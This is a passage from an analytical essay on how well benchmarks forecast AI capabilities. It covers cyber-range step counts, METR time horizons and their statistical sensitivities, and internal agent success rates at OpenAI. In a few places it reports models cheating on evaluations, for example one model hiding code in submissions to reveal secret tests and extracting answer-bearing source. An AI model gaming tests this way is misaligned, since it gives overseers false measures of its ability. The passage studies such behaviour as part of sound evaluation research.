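On the two exams, the continuous scores showed the jump too. The Brier score also improved somewhat before the jump, but because the models became less confident in their guesses, not because they knew more. On a question with four options, a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2 (lower is better), while a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 by giving each option a probability of 25%. The same effect could account for some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in 2023 when they rescored older results with the Brier score.

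Du and colleagues did not apply a finer measure to the mathematics problems. Models wrote out their answers to these problems and were unlikely to get them right by luck, so repeated sampling might have revealed rare successes before the jump.

The loss fell smoothly throughout, and a developer who knew the tipping point was 2.2 could have used it as a warning. But researchers learn such a value only after some model has passed it, and it does not carry over to models trained on other text or with another tokenizer. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that new tipping points appear at larger scales.

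### Why exam scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a second problem with multiple-choice tests. Using five families of public models and twelve benchmarks, they checked how closely the result on each question followed the computing power used in training.

For about 90% of the questions in a science set, computing power had a correlation above 0.75 with the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the options on offer, as most scoring does, reduced the share of questions with such a strong correlation to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further, and using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation.

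Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change too, and these changes do not cancel out over many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option, but at a given probability for the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

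Forecasters can easily extrapolate the log-probability of the correct answer, but it doesn't show when the model will start to choose that answer. The score they care about is the hardest to extrapolate.

Luck can also cause surprises. In the later paper *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, results fall into clusters, so a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump, or miss one, by chance. Large models are erratic on individual tasks too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection. Results on a single task are therefore an unreliable early sign of a capability, even where averages rise steadily.

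### A simulated attack in 32 steps

All these experiments used exams, short problems or small models. AISI's cyber ranges come much closer to testing the abilities that worry developers. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

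AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported results from a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one run in ten (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2, until then the strongest hacking model with public weights, averaged step 11. The same month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 must also have reached about step 11.

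The last column of the table is calculated from the average alone. As in the earlier 30-step example, the calculation assumes that a model has the same chance of success at every step and stops at its first failure.

| Model | Release | Average step reached | Complete runs | Complete runs implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
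| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Best US models in the July comparison | 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the top two | 80% |

Progress was fast after the first complete run. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3.

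### Would the step counts have given warning?

The average step count rose by about five between November and February, or about two a month. At that pace it would have reached about 20 by April, and it actually reached 22, so the earlier trend predicted the later average well.

How well the average predicted the first complete run depended on how one read it. Someone who expected complete runs only when the average came close to 32 would have predicted them for around October 2026, six months late. The calculation in the last column would have given a much earlier warning, because it implies that Opus 4.5 should have finished about one run in 13, five months before AISI reported any complete run.

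That alarm would have been somewhat premature. In every row with at least ten runs, the average implies more complete runs than there were. For Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 together, it implies about nine complete runs in 30 attempts. There were four, and chance does not easily explain the difference. Most likely, some steps are much harder than others and stop many runs at the same place. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

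An average hides obstacles like the impossible twentieth step in the earlier example, and it mixes complete runs with failed ones. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18. Kimi K3's nine failed runs averaged about 15, slightly less than the average for Opus 4.6, which never completed a run.

Opus 4.6 might also have been able to finish. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and a model that finishes one run in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten. The record therefore doesn't show whether complete success arrived suddenly in April or had been possible, though rare, since February.

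AISI also cautions that the record of a stalled run does not show why it stalled. The agent may lack the skill for that step or be unable to keep a long plan going. In the same study, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on shorter hacking tasks at all four levels of difficulty but completed about five fewer steps on the range, which suggests that separate skills are an imperfect guide to performance on the whole attack. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker of the two because it has so few ranges.

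Its second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how it would have handled the industrial part. A month later, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Starting the first version from prepared points further along, as in the milestone method, would have shown whether it could already complete the later stages.

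On at least one other test, partial credit has risen without any complete success. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks, and gives partial credit for stages along the way. UK AISI / CAISI report a score of 32% for Kimi K3, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which the best models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Results from its successors will show whether the gain in partial credit foretold complete successes.

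Partial successes may have given little warning of complete ones. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's staff were already using the newer model by late February. AISI's publications list dates its first paper-length results on the ranges, for seven models, to March. A reader of those results might have concluded that complete runs were coming, when Anthropic may already have been using a model capable of them.

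### How the budget decides what evaluators see

The counts also depend on how much computing power evaluators give the agent. AISI measures this in tokens, which cover everything the model reads and writes. The runs in the table had a limit of 100 million tokens. According to AISI, no model finished "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no complete runs even for Mythos Preview. That model was still improving when it reached the 100 million limit, so its three successes in ten are a lower bound.

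Success rates on shorter tasks also rise with larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could carry it past a threshold.

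Some successes are rare only because the token budget is too small. A larger budget can reveal them with less compute than thousands of repeated attempts, but comparisons between models are then fair only at equal budgets. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget makes progress look slower than it is. For models released in the year before the study, AISI found that the trend in the length of hacking tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

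It is less clear how far this holds outside hacking. AISI mentions results from METR suggesting that extra tokens do not help in the same way on some software tasks, and on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work.

### The missing record

To settle whether step counts foretell complete success, researchers would need to know the last step reached in every run, for many models, from well before the first complete run to well after it. AISI's charts show averages and the range from the worst run to the best. Data on individual runs would show whether models stop at many different steps or mostly at the same one, and whether they get past a common stopping point gradually or all at once. Evaluators would also need to report the token budget and check how the agent completed each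 step, since AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

More attempts per model would help a lot. If the true chance of a complete run is 8%, ten attempts will show none 43% of the time, while 36 attempts will show at least one 95% of the time. At about $85 a run, AISI's figure for Opus 4.5, 36 attempts would cost about $3,000. Building more ranges would cost far more, but two are too few to establish a rule. If the spread among early runs predicted the later rate of complete success on ten ranges with different obstacles, a developer could reasonably base a warning threshold on it. If models repeatedly stalled at one step and their next versions then finished the range, the warning would have to come while models were still stalled.

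## Does a scale keep its meaning beyond the tasks it was built on?

AISI had only two cyber ranges, too few to establish what step counts predict. METR's 228 tasks were not enough either, because by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of them. An early warning has to come from the top of a scale, near the hardest tasks that models can do. METR had few tasks there, and for most of them it had estimated rather than measured how long people would need, so its figures depended heavily on the shape of the curve it fitted.

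### How METR's tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its collection, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before the revision, and relied on estimated times for the other 26.

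In the revision, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The long trend line from 2019 therefore connects early points measured on the old tasks to later points measured on the new ones.

The added precision did not last long. In early March, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as METR estimates they have since 2023, that interval spans nearly 16 months of progress. Its upper end is also more than twice as long as METR's longest tasks, none of which takes a person over 30 hours. Only failures on long tasks can set an upper limit on a horizon estimate, and there were too few long tasks for Opus 4.6 to fail.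 Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

A success rate stops at 100%, which makes a test's ceiling obvious, but a time horizon has no upper limit. As a model passes more of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at greater lengths, including lengths at which METR has no tasks. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. The main sign of the ceiling is a widening confidence interval, which readers don't see when someone quotes only the estimate.

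In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". A month later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating made the far end of the scale even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have managed the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it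 with work it did not do. With so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could change the estimate substantially.

A second scale based on human time is also close to its ceiling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns what a model can do without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). GPT-6 Astra nearly exhausted the tests, so the estimate is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end means that progress was faster than the same researchers had forecast. Based on data up to April 2026, they had expected models to pass 7 minutes only by 2028.

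### How the shape of the curve moves a long horizon

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected an error in its curve-fitting software, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A shallower curve gives a strong model a longer horizon because most of METR's tasks are much shorter than that horizon, so the data constrain the curve mainly at shorter lengths. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success are 1.5 on a one-hour task, a success rate of 82%, and fall by 0.6 with each doubling of the length. They reach zero after 2.5 doublings, which gives a horizon of 5.7 hours. If they fall by only 0.55 per doubling, the horizon is 6.6 hours, although the model's results on one-hour tasks are the same. For a weak model, whose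 horizon is shorter than most of the tasks, a shallower curve gives a shorter horizon.

Failures on very easy tasks tilt the curve in the same way. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate even occasional failures there. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

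A model's estimated ability to do day-long work shouldn't fall because the model got better at five-minute jobs. METR therefore tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional slips and methods that assume no particular shape. The longest 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of 2. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The method that predicted best gives every model the same slope, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

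The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few research problems in RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar problems elsewhere, so these successes are probably genuine. Even so, they show that a twelve-hour horizon can depend heavily on a handful of tasks.

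### Errors in the human times

Any errors in the human times also carry over to a scale built from them. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The largest of many noisy measurements tend to be overestimates, so METR thinks most of its longest tasks are really somewhat shorter than recorded, which would mean that it has overestimated the strongest models' horizons.

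A little algebra shows why this affects horizons more than doubling times. Let m be the average logarithm of the tasks' lengths, and let b be the share of the variation in the recorded logarithms that reflects real differences in length. If the noise is random and the logarithms follow a bell curve, then approximately

log(recorded horizon) − m = (log(true horizon) − m) / b

Suppose the typical task takes 15 minutes and b is 0.9. A model with a true horizon of 8 hours is five doublings above the typical task, but its recorded horizon will be 5.6 doublings above it. That is nearly 12 hours, almost 50% too long. But two models truly one doubling apart will appear 1.11 doublings apart, so the measured doubling time will be only 10% too short. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the same contrast in METR's data.

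The formula assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones, which statisticians call classical error. Sometimes the true times scatter around the recorded one, which is called Berkson error. METR's flat rating of eight hours for every RE-Bench problem is a likely example, since some of those problems presumably take less time than others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a November reanalysis of METR's published runs, finds that classical error inflates distances on the time scale, while Berkson error leaves them unchanged. Its sensitivity analysis puts the effect at 5.8% and 10.9%. METR has mostly estimates for the longest tasks, so it is hard to know which kind of error is more common there.

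METR tried to correct for the noise with a method called SIMEX. It added extra random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. This is shaky because it extrapolates into a region with no data. As a cruder check, METR also counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so exaggerated times for the longest tasks cannot fully explain those results.

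The last column of this table converts METR's figures into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every 4.3 months.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | 4.3 |
| Removing the penalty on steep slopes | down by up to 20% | up to 1.4 |
| Another reasonable curve | down by up to 35% | up to 2.7 |
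| Private tasks only, for Opus 4.6 | down by 40% | 3.2 |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | down by 10% to 15% | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | down by about 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | 2.2, possibly 0 to 5.7 |

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 already reflects the removal of the penalty, and most of the other changes would lower it further, so it was probably still too high. The effects overlap, so they can't be added up. Horizons were growing so fast that each effect equals a few months of progress at most. The estimates aren't reliable enough to show whether a model can do a particular ten-hour job, but the errors are tolerable for planning safeguards a year or two ahead.

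### What a doubling of human time is worth

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve f that can bend but never turns downwards:

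ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own ability α, while the slope β and the curve f are the same for all models. METR had also tried a separate spline for each model, but these predicted no better than a straight line. Sharing one curve lets the results of all 26 models determine its shape, so luck on a few tasks distorts it less.

Nguyen and Fithian's second version adds item response theory, so that tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is the value of f for its human time, plus a deviation shared across its task family and a deviation of its own. This version also allows for AI models often passing a task in every run or failing it in every run. On results not used in the fitting, it predicted success better overall than a straight line with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

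The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult, on average, than one that takes two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose that a model's log-odds of success stay the same as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30, and fall by 0.6 with each doubling in length elsewhere. Going from 2 minutes to 30 would then take no new ability, while going from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours would require a gain of 2.3 units, although each is 3.9 doublings. A developer who had only tasks of up to two minutes, and who had seen horizons double every seven months, would expect models to reach half-hour tasks 27 months after two-minute ones, when in fact they would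 reach both at the same time.

The same could happen beyond METR's longest tasks. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-day tasks, extending the trend will give a date that is too late, or too early if difficulty rises more steeply there. Results on shorter tasks can't settle which it is. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially when a collection grows to include longer tasks. The plot would at least reveal a flat stretch once models had started to pass some of the tasks in it.

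The flat stretch does less harm to comparisons between models. If all AI models have the same slope, METR's horizon is 2^(α/β), so its logarithm is the ability α in different units. METR's method therefore orders and spaces the models by their results, much as item response theory would, and uses the human times only to label the scale. The labels are least reliable where the curve is flat, because a small error in ability there can change a horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

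So a reader of METR's chart can trust the order and spacing of the models more than a statement such as "this model can do 15-minute tasks". But the reader can trust them only for tasks like METR's, because the models' abilities are estimated from results on those tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It compares METR's logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with human time, and the two give very similar rankings and horizons of roughly the same size. But it treats the horizons as specific to the benchmark, because they depend on which people set the times and which problems the models attempted.

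### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR replaced the exhausted task collection on 20 November 2026. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' update says that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". The new collection contains tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and it raised the top of the scale enough to give models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week.

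The longer scale is less well supported, because most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, as Faisal reports. If these are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Random errors would largely average out, and the mean of ten independent estimates would usually be within a factor of about 1.5 of the true value, but a bias shared by all the estimators would remain. If they judged one-hour tasks correctly but doubled the length of week-long ones, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours would appear to have one of 40, and growth would look faster than it was.

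The update also contains a capability index, the MCI. An index can be built without data on how long tasks take people, as Epoch AI's is, but it then lacks the familiar unit that distinguishes METR's scale. METR may have little choice but to accept this as tasks become too long for anyone to time.

Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. METR added tasks that call for judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The same models could complete programming tasks that take a person a week.

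A count of useful designs has a floor effect, since every model gets zero. The staff's ratings are partial credit given by experts, and they show progress that the count misses. Faisal reports that the staff rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". However, a rating with a few steps does not measure how much the designs improved from one step to the next. It is also not obvious how a design can be above the bar and still not be good enough to use, unless METR sets a higher standard for evaluations it would actually run.

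METR (2026) had already turned to a few difficult tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. It spent ten working days in September on five tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not check it against any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Five well-chosen tasks can inform a judgement about one model, but they are far too few to build a scale.

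Faisal notes that judgement tasks are also few in the November collection, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Every result needs a human grader, and graders may disagree. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty here, because a researcher who spends longer choosing a research direction doesn't necessarily choose a better one.

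A plausible cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's original tasks are of that kind, so the scale measures the abilities that training improves fastest. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models do worse on them. A developer worried about a model that could run a research programme by itself would overestimate progress from the checkable tasks and learn almost nothing from the open-ended ones.

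### Ability in the record of solved tasks

Harder tasks are expensive, so some researchers have looked for more information in the tasks that models already solve. Two models may both get full marks on a hacking challenge, one directly and the other after many false starts. The transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did, shows this difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts are enough to estimate how capable a model is.

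The researchers simulated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, programming and hacking. They took seven or eight models from one half-year as references and tried to place eight models from the next half-year against them. They counted an item as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it. They gave the methods only correct solutions to the saturated items and used the remaining, harder items to measure the new models' real ability.

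The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges which one shows more ability. The researchers then used the known abilities of the reference models to turn these comparisons into a score. The mean squared error over 16 new models was 0.26, 5.3 times lower than for a baseline using only the saturated scores. Because the errors are squared, the typical error was about 2.3 times smaller. The baseline is also easy to beat. Every model solves all the saturated items, so the baseline can only give each new model the average ability of the older ones, as if there had been no progress in half a year. Adding the usual half-yearly gain to that average would probably have beaten the baseline too.

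Pairwise judging was still clearly better than the other methods in the study. Scoring each transcript by itself and using a numerical summary of the text both had a squared error of about 1.0. Simple features such as length did slightly better, at 0.86, but none of the three predicted the new models' abilities significantly better than the baseline.

Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 in hacking and from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming. Removing the record of how models used their tools raised the error about as much in hacking but did not raise it in programming. This matters for outside testers because companies with closed models do not consistently release the reasoning. Mainly for this reason, the researchers chose reasoning models with public weights.

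The method failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models arrived. Judges that had learned from the models of late 2024 underestimated these new models, which worked through problems in a way that the reference models did not. A developer most needs a warning when new models differ from earlier ones in this way. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging was no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-years that the researchers tested. It did consistently well in programming and hacking, but the data for those fields go back only to late 2025.

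Anthropic could have tried this on Cybench, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. The company had the full transcripts, including the reasoning, and older models of known ability for comparison. A judge might well have noticed that Mythos Preview solved the challenges more easily. It is much less certain that the judge would have recognised the size of the jump, given how the method performed after the last big change in how models work.

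### Requiring success every time

Evaluators can also make an easy test harder by requiring a model to succeed several times in a row. Two models that succeed 98% and 96% of the time look almost the same on a single try. Over ten independent tries, the first passes every time on 82% of the items and the second on 66%.

Most of the benefit comes from the extra attempts. On a test of 50 items with one attempt each, the expected difference between these two models is one item, or 0.6 standard errors. With ten attempts per item, the difference is 1.8 standard errors if we count the items a model always passes, and 1.9 if we count all the failures in the same 500 attempts. The stricter score makes the difference easier to see, but evaluators who already run each task several times could get the same information from the average.

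The calculation also assumes that failures are random. A model that always passes 48 of the 50 items and always fails the other two scores 96% however many attempts the evaluators require. Real models are somewhere between random and fully consistent failure, as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks. Comparing the two scores can therefore show whether a model makes occasional slips everywhere or lacks a few particular skills, which a single attempt cannot show.

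The 80% time horizon also requires reliability, though less strictly. It is sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which suggests that a stricter requirement would be too. If a test requires ten successes in a row on a faulty item that wrongly rejects one correct answer in 20, a perfect model will fail 40% of the time. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts, so even a careful person would not get full marks on a long enough series.

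Consistency is worth measuring when one mistake would ruin an attack, as it might during an intrusion into a well-defended network. But a low consistency score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. A model that completes a dangerous task half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of completing it ten times in a row, yet an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

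## Do higher readings mean more danger in the world?

A higher reading on any of these scales is indirect evidence of danger. Evaluators choose tasks partly because they are easy to mark, but an attacker has to succeed against a real target, and agents speed up AI research only if they help with real projects. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the work its researchers give to agents, which allow a more direct comparison.

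### Delegated work at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them.

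Success varied even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models. If the two kinds of task were equally long and the slope were 0.6, which is typical of METR's data, that gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in time horizon.

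Two success rates are just enough to fit METR's curve. This table uses the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the typical task length.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

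By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks. But the horizon is far shorter than the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new collection.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could have raised the success rate. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

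An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, explains how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged each task's outcome, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison uses an updated method. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. As with the guided scores on Cybench, success with such help matters mainly when the concern is a person misusing a model.

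### How Naam arrives at a ratio of 33

Naam uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. At 80% success, Naam finds the benchmark horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. A second comparison uses an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The ratios are then 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

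The 12-minute figure is fairly close to the 16 minutes in the table. Google's similar figure also makes it less likely that the short horizon is a quirk of OpenAI's classifier.

The benchmark side of the ratio is less certain because nobody measured those horizons. Naam infers them from scores on Epoch AI's capability index by extending a line fitted to older, weaker models. Claude Fable 5 set the index's record in June, and the earlier conversion, based on the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, put its 50% horizon at about 31 hours. Horizons at 80% are usually four to six times shorter, so Claude Fable 5's would be 5 to 8 hours. That is 26 to 39 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which fits the ratio of 33 much better than the ratio of 133.

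The choice of 80% also widens the gap. A ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80%, or perhaps 26 to 40 hours at 50%. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, so the ratio at 50% would be only 12 to 18. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts. The 80% horizon also hardly changes in the table while the 50% horizon more than doubles, so agents got much better at long tasks but apparently not much more reliable on short ones.

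Part of the ratio may arise because METR and OpenAI base their task times on different kinds of workers. METR times contractors who are new to a project, and the people who maintained METR's software were 5 to 18 times faster than such contractors. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then shrink to between about 2 and 7.

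Requests that nobody could complete would have a similar effect. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or may leave out information the agent needs. Naam lists such tasks among critics' objections. Suppose that 15% of requests fail however good the agent is, and that success on the rest follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. The impossible requests make its 80% horizon about five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. METR removes such tasks from its collection when it finds them.

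Together, the two effects could shorten the internal horizon by a factor of 25 to 90, enough to explain most or all of the 33-fold gap even if agents are equally capable in both settings. But nobody has measured either effect on OpenAI's tasks, and other kinds of selection lengthen the internal horizon. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well, so the success rate on all research tasks of the same length would be lower than 46%. Naam is probably right that anyone who expected agents inside OpenAI to match their benchmark horizons would be badly disappointed, but the ratio does not show that the benchmarks exaggerate ability by a factor of 33.

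### Messy tasks and work judged as a whole

Some of the gap probably does reflect ability. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors", ways in which real tasks tend to be harder than METR's, and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. For instance, the setting of a real task may change while the agent is working, or the agent may have to use a limited resource sparingly or deal with other agents.

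Models did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that none succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's headline result because those tasks are closer to real engineering. Those models date from early 2025 or before. OpenAI's agents have since succeeded on well over 30% of real tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests that messiness delays models' success without preventing it. However, the two sets of tasks are too different to be used to calculate a rate of progress.

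If messiness lowered every model's log-odds of success by the same 1.2 units, all time horizons would be a quarter as long and the doubling time would not change. A forecast from clean tasks would then be about nine months early, which is two doublings at METR's 4.3 months each. The penalty could also shrink as models improve, and horizons on messy work would then grow faster than those on METR's tasks.

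Scores also depend on how evaluators mark the work. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests mark it. Code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that a project's maintainers would reject it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A research team has to build on its agents' code for months, so untidy work slows it down. An attacker can discard an exploit after it works once, so an automatic test of whether it works measures most of what the attacker cares about. Marking work as a whole should therefore lower estimates of how much agents speed up research more than it lowers estimates of how well they write exploits. Other kinds of messiness do hinder attackers, since real networks have defenders who react.

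### Human time outside software

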